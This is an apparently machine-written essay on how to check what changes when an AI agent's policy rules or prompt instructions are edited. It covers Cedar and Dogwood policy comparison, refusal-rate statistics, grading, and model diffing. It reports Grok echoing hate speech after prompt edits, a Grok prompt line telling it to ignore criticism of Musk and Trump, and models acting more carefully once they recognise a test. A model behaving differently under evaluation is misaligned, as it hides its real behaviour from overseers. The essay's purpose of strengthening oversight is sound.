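The readings disagree only about refunds of up to $100 on older orders. Comparing them could produce a question for the owner: "A customer wants $60 back on a 45-day-old order. Should the agent ask you first?" If the owner says yes, the exception is broad, and if no, it is narrow. Asking about a $150 refund on the same order would be useless, because the agent has to ask the owner first under both readings.

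The way someone edits the rules can accidentally determine whether the exception is broad or narrow. Suppose the new rule permits refunds up to $200 on orders no older than 30 days. If it replaces the old rule, the exception is broad. If someone adds it and keeps the old one, the exception is narrow, because the old rule still permits small refunds on older orders.

### From plain language to Cedar

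AgentCore lets users describe rules in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The system validates the draft against a schema that it generates from the agent's tool descriptions, then uses Cedar's analysis to look for mistakes, such as a rule that permits everything or one whose conditions can never hold. In one of AWS's examples, a rule requires a customer to be in both the "Gold" and "Platinum" tiers because someone wrote "and" instead of "or". The system uses such findings to guide corrections.

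These checks catch rules that hardly anyone would want. They can't show which reading of the refund instruction the owner meant, because both readings permit some refunds and deny others. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets* lists seven possible findings for a generated rule: valid, invalid, not translatable, allows everything, allows nothing, denies everything, and denies nothing. None of them refers to an earlier version of the rule.

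Cedar can compare versions of a policy. AWS demonstrates this with an agent that gives bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An edit limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the new text look stricter. The analysis reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds, which the edit did not touch.

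AWS offers this comparison as a separate open-source command-line tool. AWS's *update_policy* documents AgentCore's own function for editing a rule, which validates the new rule and then replaces the old one. The function returns the new rule and its status, but no comparison. To find out what an edit changes, users therefore have to keep a copy of the old rules and run the command-line tool.

### Rules about earlier actions

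Cedar evaluates one tool call at a time. It can block a $150 refund, but it has no record of whether the owner approved it ten minutes ago. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how a model translates a bank's rulebook into Dogwood. One rule in the rulebook requires a supervisor's approval within the past 30 minutes for any refund above $500. The shop owner's condition, "without asking me", could be written the same way.

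However, InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support conditions on earlier calls. If the refund rule requires the owner's prior approval, those tools can no longer compare its versions.

A partial comparison should still be possible. Dogwood turns each condition on earlier calls into a field, which it fills in before Cedar decides. A comparison tool could treat each field as an unknown yes/no value. The tool would miss no change for any given history of calls, but it could report changes that can't happen, as Margrave does with time limits.

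As in the conference software, an edit can change the history that later decisions depend on. For example, an edit that blocks identity checks would also block every transfer that requires a successful check.

A one-word difference between rules can also change a decision. InfoQ describes a $5,000 limit on transfers and an agent that requests three $2,000 transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers permits all three, because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. The bank's rulebook limits the amount "transferred" in 12 hours to $50,000, which fits either rule. AWS's translator counted requests as the safer option.

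Editing a Dogwood rule has side effects that no comparison of the rules would show. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, adding or updating a rule about earlier calls ends the agent's open sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history. Approvals from the old session no longer count, and an agent that had reached its hourly refund limit can start again from zero. This reset happens even if the edit doesn't change the rule's meaning. AWS provides a log-only mode for trying out a new rule, similar to Entra's report-only mode.

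The translator doesn't turn some sentences into rules, for example appeals to good judgement and limits that apply across several sessions. Suppose the bank lowers a customer's daily limit across all sessions from ten transfers to five. Neither version of that sentence has a rule, so comparing the rules would return "equivalent" even though the instruction has changed. A reviewer therefore needs to see the list of untranslated sentences beside the verdict.

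### Checking answers, and searching every order of actions

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks also translate documents into formal logic, but they test what a model writes instead of which tools it calls. If a chatbot tells a customer that a 45-day-old order qualifies for a refund, the checks can test that claim against the shop's policy. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* lists possible results including "valid", "invalid" and "impossible". "Impossible" can mean that the policy contradicts itself.

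AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) introduced a way to improve these policies using plain-language tests. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the system diagnoses failed tests and proposes corrections to the logic, and the user approves each one. A correction could still change results in untested cases.

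A newer service, AWS Greenlight, controls tool calls. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that it was released as a preview on 1 December 2026. *AWS推出Greenlight* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that a language model drafts the rules and a solver then searches every possible order of tool calls for one that would break them. The search happens before the rules take effect. Greenlight also proposes revised rules over time, which a team can compare and approve.

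The search could find dangerous combinations of individually harmless calls. But its proofs assume that the tools' outputs are correct, so they don't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". Analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is right.

### How accurate the translations are

AWS writes that checking drafts with Cedar's analysis "significantly improves" their accuracy, but gives no figures. For Automated Reasoning checks, it reports up to 99% accuracy when the translation into logic is unambiguous. That figure is of little use to the shop owner, because the refund instruction is ambiguous.

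Vatsa and colleagues measured how well GPT-4 writes AWS access policies. They used 47 reference policies, 40 from AWS user forums and seven that they wrote themselves. For each one, a software engineer wrote a loose description in English, and GPT-4 turned the description into a policy. The researchers then used Quacky to compare the result with the reference policy.

In most cases the two policies were incomparable. The researchers examined these policies by hand, found them too broad, and blamed the imprecise descriptions.

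When the engineer used a structured notation, with lines such as "ALLOW user:alice READ bucket:public-bucket/", GPT-4 produced a more precise policy in most cases. But an engineer who can write such lines has already done much of the translation, including deciding what the rule should cover.

In a separate test, GPT-4 received 100 lists of individual requests, each marked as allowed or denied, and wrote a policy to match each list. Every policy had valid syntax, and on average they decided 83.82% of the requests correctly. A policy that permitted everything could score higher, because the lists had 30 to 150 allowed requests but only 5 to 20 denied ones. On a list with 90 allowed and 12 denied, it would score 88%. The test was also artificial, because the researchers generated the requests at random and a list might not follow any simple rule.

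GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably make fewer outright mistakes. But if the description leaves out information, even a better model can only produce a guess or a question about what is missing.

The researchers could detect GPT-4's errors because they had reference policies. The shop owner has none, and AWS acknowledges that its validation does not confirm that a rule matches what its author intended. AWS returns each Dogwood rule beside the original sentence so that a person can compare them.

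### Catching a wrong translation

A comparison of two sets of rules is exact for those rules, whether or not they match what the principal meant. But some translation errors show up in the change set. If the owner meant the narrow exception and the translator produced the broad one, the comparison would show that the agent can no longer make small refunds on older orders, and the owner might well notice.

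The opposite error is harder to catch. If the owner meant the broad exception and the translator produced the narrow one, the comparison would show only the higher limit on recent orders, which the owner expected. Small refunds on older orders would not appear in the change set, because the agent could make them before and still can. A reviewer therefore also has to check for missing changes.

Comparing two versions can also miss errors that affect both. AWS warns that a rule and a tool must use the same units. If the refund tool counts in cents, limits of 100 and 200 mean $1 and $2. The comparison would correctly report a higher limit on recent orders, even though both versions are wrong.

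One remedy is to produce several translations and test whether they are equivalent. AgentCore's generator already returns policy options for the user to review, according to AWS's *start-policy-generation*, so an operator could compare those. Checking that five translations agree takes four comparisons. If two translations disagree, the operator can ask the principal about a request on which they differ, such as the $60 refund.

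Agreement between translators is weaker evidence of a correct reading when their errors are correlated. If three translators each misread a certain kind of sentence 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will misread it only 0.1% of the time. But language models learn from similar data and may favour the same reading. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong 10% of the time, and the equivalence test will detect none of those errors. Using different models, or telling one of them to look for a second plausible reading, should help.

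The other remedy is to have the principal confirm examples. This works even if every translator chose the same wrong reading, but only if the examples include a request on which that reading fails, so the operator should not rely only on disagreements between translations. For the refund instruction, useful examples would include small and large refunds on both recent and older orders, a refund of exactly $200, and an order exactly 30 days old. Two $150 refunds on one recent order would show whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order.

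Each yes/no answer can at best halve the number of possible readings, so telling four readings apart takes at least two questions. A long instruction could require many more, and a principal asked too many may start answering yes without thinking. It makes sense to ask first about requests on which the translations disagree, then about requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

The operator can also keep the answers as tests. If the owner says the agent may pay the $60 refund without asking, any later version of the rules that denies the refund will fail the test, and the operator can then check whether the owner has changed their mind.

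## Comparing an AI model's behaviour under the old and new instruction

Many instructions can't be translated faithfully into rules. Suppose the shop's agent also answers questions about products, and the owner adds the instruction "Be careful with health claims." No gateway can apply this to a tool call. The model interprets the instruction again in each conversation, so the owner has to run the model with and without it and compare the responses.

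### Two distributions in place of two decisions

A policy gives one decision on each request, but a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can produce many responses, some more likely than others. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), a professional prompt writer complained that a single output from one model could equally have come from another.

Let $P_{old}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives response $y$ to input $x$ under the old instruction, and $P_{new}(y \mid x)$ the same probability under the new one. The direct counterpart of the change set would be the set of inputs on which these two distributions differ. But almost any edit shifts the probabilities slightly on almost every input, so this set would usually contain nearly every input.

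A reviewer can instead pick a property of the response, such as whether the assistant declines to answer, and compare how often it occurs:

$$\Delta(x) = p_{new}(x) - p_{old}(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability that a response to $x$ has the property. Nobody can calculate it from the wording of the instruction, so the reviewer estimates it by collecting many responses and having a person or another model grade each one. A comparison of such estimates can miss a real change or suggest one that isn't there, so it is neither sound nor complete in the sense used for policies.

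The choice of which property to compare also matters. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) found that a prompt can change which evidence a model selects for a claim without improving its final verdict, so someone who graded only the verdicts would miss the change in evidence.

### Twelve refusals against twenty

Suppose the assistant declines to answer 12 of 100 customers' questions under the old instruction and 20 of 100 under the new one. To judge whether chance could explain the rise, divide it by its standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies between samples:

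$$z = \frac{\hat p_{new} - \hat p_{old}}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{old}}+\frac{1}{n_{new}}\right)}}$$

The hats mark observed shares, $n$ is the number of runs, and $\hat p$ is the share of refusals in the two samples combined, here 16%. If the edit had no effect, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time.

| Runs of each version | Refusals, old | Refusals, new | Standard error | $z$ |
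| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 12 | 20 | 5.2 points | 1.5 |
| 400 | 48 | 80 | 2.6 points | 3.1 |

If the edit changed nothing, a gap this large would still appear about 12% of the time with 100 runs per instruction, but about 0.2% of the time with 400.

The smaller test doesn't show that the edit is harmless, though. If the true rates are 12% and 20%, 100 runs of each version will produce a $z$ above 1.96 only about a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 325 runs of each.

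Asking the same questions under both versions often helps. Let $b$ be the number of questions that the assistant declines only under the new instruction, and $c$ the number it declines only under the old one. McNemar's test uses just these:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If 8 questions switch from answer to refusal and none switch back, $z$ is 2.8. If 18 switch to refusal and 10 switch back, the refusal totals are still 12 and 20, but $z$ is 1.5. In the second case, 28 customers got a different outcome, even though the totals differ by only 8.

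### Running the same instruction twice

Some of those 28 answers might have switched without any edit. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, five times each at several "temperatures", a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest word, it was still between 4.9% and 12%. (Two single runs would disagree less often than this, because a request counts if any of its five runs differs.)

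Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still give varying answers at temperature 0, the setting that ought to remove the randomness. The main reason, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), is that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. This slightly changes the rounding in the calculations, which can change a word early in a response and therefore the rest of it.

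The formula for $z$ doesn't account for such disturbances, because it assumes that every run of a version is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. If someone runs the old instruction on a quiet Sunday and the new one on a busy Monday, server load could produce a difference that looks like an effect of the edit.

A reviewer should therefore also compare the old instruction with itself, using the same inputs, grader and number of runs. If these comparisons give a $z$ beyond ±1.96 much more than 5% of the time, the formula understates the ordinary variation. Alternating between the two versions, instead of finishing one before starting the other, prevents time-of-day effects from biasing the comparison.

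LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports making runs exactly reproducible, with an average slowdown of 34%. But reproducible differences are not necessarily meaningful. Many models receive today's date in their hidden instructions. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only that date, keeping everything else fixed so that identical runs gave identical text. Across six open models and four benchmarks, moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of test items between correct and incorrect. For two random dates in 2024–2026 the median was 6.6%, but the switches largely cancelled out, and overall accuracy typically moved by only about 2 points.

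An edit to the health-claims instruction that switches 4% of answers may have no more effect than changing the date would. A useful control is a placebo edit, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) uses this idea in a statistical test of whether responses differ more than they would under irrelevant rewording. The test needs many responses, because its guarantee requires the number of responses per rewording to grow faster than the square of the number of rewordings.

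### Choosing the inputs

Developers often rerun a fixed set of inputs after every edit, a practice called regression testing. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small set of important cases and past failures. Its tests check for new breaches, such as weaker refusals or factual errors, and do not require the output text to stay identical.

A model can also write the inputs. *PromptPex* (2025) extracts the rules that a prompt sets for its outputs and generates tests for each one. The extracted rules had an agreement score of 96.8% with the prompts' constraints. Such tests are good for checking an edit's intended effect but less suited to finding side effects, which may concern something the prompt never mentions.

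Lin and Liu (2026), in *Instruction Bleed*, looked for such a side effect in an agent that scores how well a candidate fits a job. They edited modules of the agent's instructions that should not affect the score, then ran 12 job descriptions three times under each version. Adding an irrelevant type of job to a shared file raised the average score by 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.31. Adding 200 lines about recipes had no detectable effect, and neither did changing the formatting. None of the edits changed a recommendation, so a test that recorded only recommendations would have missed the rise in score.

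The evidence is modest because it covers only twelve job descriptions, and Lin and Liu chose the score they thought this edit was most likely to affect. Still, it suggests that a reviewer should include inputs the edit isn't about, and record scores as well as final decisions.

Borderline inputs deserve extra attention because a small shift in the model's judgement can change the decision. In Larsen's tests of one model, 89% of requests involving copyrighted text got unstable labels, whereas none of those about self-harm did. Each borderline input also needs more runs, because this instability makes its results noisy.

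Results for single inputs are noisy, but an overall average can hide a problem in one area. *CASPER* (2026) therefore tests groups of related inputs and prioritises the groups according to the change made. However, each group gets only a share of the runs, which makes a change within it harder to detect. If a reviewer splits 400 runs of each version evenly among ten groups, each group gets 40, and a rise from 12% to 20% within one group gives a $z$ of only about 1.

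The test inputs may also fail to reveal an edit's effect. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), people revised a prompt using one of two interfaces, and the researchers compared outputs on 20 held-out questions. An average of 3.25 outputs changed with one interface and 4.25 with the other, and four people's revisions changed none. Ordinary variation could account for some of these changes. Zahran and colleagues found that changing only how many requests a computer processes together switched the results for 4.2% of items, or about one in 20.

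### Searching for disagreement

A reviewer can also search for inputs on which the two versions disagree. A solver's counterexample proves that a policy edit changed a decision, but two sampled responses from an AI model may differ by chance. If an edit to the instruction has no effect and the reviewer tests each of 1,000 inputs at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will appear to have changed. The reviewer then has to rerun those inputs and judge them only on the new responses.

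Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often an automated search reports false patterns without this step. They had AI agents look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. When the agents relied on their own judgement, at least 40% of the patterns they reported were false, whichever search method they used.

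The researchers then let the agents use half their queries to propose patterns and the rest to test them on fresh responses. The test gives each pattern an "e-value", roughly the money a gambler who started with $1 would have after betting that the pattern exists. To keep the expected share of false patterns below 10% when testing 20 candidates, the procedure reports the top $k$ only if each has an e-value of at least $200/k$. For example, a single pattern needs an e-value of at least 200, while five patterns reported together need at least 40 each.

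This reduced the share of false patterns to around 10%, but the agents found 36% fewer true ones with the same number of queries. DISCO, a new method from the same researchers, recovers some of this loss by setting the threshold according to how many patterns the agent tested.

Some searches use the models' probabilities instead of sampled responses. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds kinds of text that one model generates more easily than another, some as specific as "were" in "if you were". This could reveal differences too subtle to show up in a small sample, but a reader would still have to judge whether they matter.

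### Grading the responses

Grading thousands of responses by hand takes too long, so researchers usually have a language model do it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes one careful procedure, used in OpenAI's tests of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Guo and Wolfe wrote 596 short conversations with the help of AI models, each with a note on what counts as compliance. A grading model receives the Model Spec, the conversation and the note, and scores the response five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. The researchers checked the notes against example responses that people had labelled.

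GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These figures compare models under one version of the document, and Guo and Wolfe warn that older models were trained under earlier versions. Testing an edit to the document or to a prompt would require holding the model and the grading standard fixed. *SpecEval* (2025) also compares models, testing 16 from six developers against written specifications and averaging three graders' scores for some results.

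Grading errors can hide a change. If a grader mislabels 10% of responses at random, refusal rates of 12% and 20% will appear as 19.6% and 26%, shrinking the gap from 8 points to 6.4. Errors that depend on style are worse. If an edit makes the assistant more apologetic, a grader might mistake apologetic answers for refusals and report a change in willingness that never happened.

Larsen's two graders agreed on 89.1% of responses. For the same model, one found that 27.3% of requests received inconsistent labels across all settings, and the other found 32%. A reviewer should therefore use the same grader for both versions, hide which version produced each response, and check a sample by hand. The instruction itself is sometimes unclear, so the graders in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) could also answer "ambiguous".

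### Putting the differences into words

Grading finds only the kinds of change that someone thought to grade. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model propose what to look for:

1. Group related prompts and collect responses to each from both versions.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of responses from one group, and have it describe how the versions differ.
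3. Give the description to another model, along with new responses whose source is hidden, and have it score which version each response fits better.
4. Keep the description if these scores separate the two versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

One test of this method compared a single model's responses with and without an added instruction to adopt a persona. It covered 36 personas, and the prompts for each were only about other subjects. In every run, at least one description identified the persona, and on average 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. Given one new response from each version, a typical description could be used to tell which version wrote which response, and this would be right 94% of the time. Each description cost about $0.09.

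A persona is a much larger edit than "Be careful with health claims", so these results don't show how well the method would find a subtle change. Pope and colleagues also tested three changes to models themselves. In one, editing ten facts made a model start bringing up Albania and the USSR, which standard yes/no tests had missed. In another, researchers had trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The method found no differences on prompts about personality, but about ten on prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements. It evidently doesn't produce false differences every time it is used, but its findings depend heavily on the prompts.

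The descriptions need careful reading because they often combine several differences. A description can pass the test because one part is right, even if another part is wrong.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 prompts from real users. Their methods found undocumented changes, including more frequent use of tables. A count confirmed this, with tables in 0.7% of the older version's responses and 13.9% of the newer one's. But the same methods failed on a model trained to assume its user is a woman. The assumption rarely showed in responses to those prompts, so no comparison of the responses could have found it.

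### Tracing a change to particular lines

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July brought outdated instructions back into use. xAI noticed the bad responses the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours.

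To find the cause, xAI ran "ablations", removing parts of the instructions and testing the model again. It blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The third was an instruction to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech.

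The line about tone would probably be harmless in a thread about cooking, so a comparison would need threads with extremist posts to show its effect reliably. Engadget reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without any prompting, so a large sample of ordinary threads might also have revealed the problem. xAI's statement gives no failure rates with and without each line, so outsiders can't judge how much each one contributed.

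Removing one line at a time from the new instruction can also mislead. If either of two added lines is enough to cause rude replies, removing just one changes nothing, so neither appears to be the cause. Adding each line separately to the old instruction would show that both are. But if replies become rude only when both lines are present, adding them separately would have no effect, while removing either would stop the rudeness. A reviewer should therefore run both tests.

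Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a less dramatic case in its programming agent, Claude Code. A line added on 16 April 2026 limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the line on 20 April.

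Effects of this size are hard to detect. If an edit lowers the share of solved tasks from 70% to 67%, you need about 3,750 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number. Two other changes to Claude Code were causing complaints around the same time, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to the prompt.

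### Conversations and tasks with many steps

Most of these tests examine a single response. In a long task, a small difference at one step changes the model's input at the next. Suppose an edit has a 2% chance of altering each step in a 50-step task. The probability that at least one step changes is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, and every step after the first change may also differ.

One solution is to compare only the outcomes of complete tasks. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that a programming agent may solve or fail a given task by chance, so it repeats many of its runs before comparing two ways of working. Repetition is slow when each run takes hours.

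A method that takes less work is to save a conversation, stop it at a certain step and compare the next action under the two instructions. This shows where the behaviour first changes, but it covers only situations that arose under the old instruction. If the new wording makes the shop's assistant ask customers about allergies, their answers will lead to conversations that no saved record contains. The conference software had the same problem, since an edit could change which states the system reached.

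Comparing the steps a model takes isn't enough either. *Taxi* (2026) examined agents that investigate possible security flaws. Two different models working on the same case behaved more alike than one model working on two cases. Yet in one case, two models read the same three files in the same order and reached opposite verdicts.

Some failures appear only in unusual sessions. Another of Anthropic's changes was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. The change passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. A test set of short, fresh conversations would miss an instruction that fails under similar conditions.

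### When the model recognises a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and they may then behave more carefully than they would with a customer. This can hide the effect of an edit. Suppose the shop's assistant identifies half the test questions as tests and answers those with the same caution under both instructions. A true rise of 8 percentage points in refusals would then appear as 4, and detecting it would take roughly four times as many runs.

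The edit can also change how easily the model recognises that it is being tested. If the new instruction contains an obviously invented shop name, the model may become more cautious for that reason alone, and the reviewer would wrongly attribute the added caution to the sentence about health claims.

Even the date can change how a model behaves. Zahran and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to respond to it in this way. A test that always uses the same date would miss the change.

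Real customers' questions make better test inputs than invented ones, but the model may still notice other signs that it is being tested, such as tools that return fake data. The most realistic comparison is to give the new instruction to a small random share of live conversations and grade both groups. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts for prompt changes that might reduce quality. The drawback is that some customers receive the new instruction before anyone knows whether it is safe.

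### What developers publish when instructions change

Publishing an instruction's text can be enough when the wording makes its effect clear. In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's public prompt telling it to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI removed the line after people pointed it out.

The July failure was harder to predict. *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* notes that xAI blamed different lines from those the outlet had earlier reported as new additions to the prompt. After the incident, xAI published Grok's new prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) shows excerpts from several edits made within one week, including a line added on 12 July that gives Grok a dry sense of humour. The published text does not show how often these edits change Grok's replies.

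Outsiders who compare prompts have the same difficulty. Mikhail (2025), in *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, reconstructed two versions of Claude Code's unpublished prompt and found 7 added lines and 26 removed ones. Mikhail calls the changes minor. That is true of the text, but their effect on the model's behaviour may not have been minor, given the effect of a single line about length the following April.

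OpenAI publishes a changelog for the Model Spec and separate release notes for its models, and *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) cites both. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also commits to further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour, for example through system messages. Guo and Wolfe's tests also measure compliance rates for each model. But OpenAI changes its models as well as the document, so we can't tell from a higher rate what any particular edit did.

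GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* finds significant gaps in the public evidence on whether models follow their specifications. Much of that evidence comes from general test results and from reports written after something went wrong, like those from xAI and Anthropic.

Developers sometimes report a measured result along with an edit. *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* (Ashley, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Code's prompt by more than 80% for its Claude 5 models and found no measurable loss on its internal coding tests. This result is more informative than a list of deleted lines, but it covers only coding performance. A user who wants to know whether the agent now asks for permission less often, or admits mistakes less readily, would need a different comparison.
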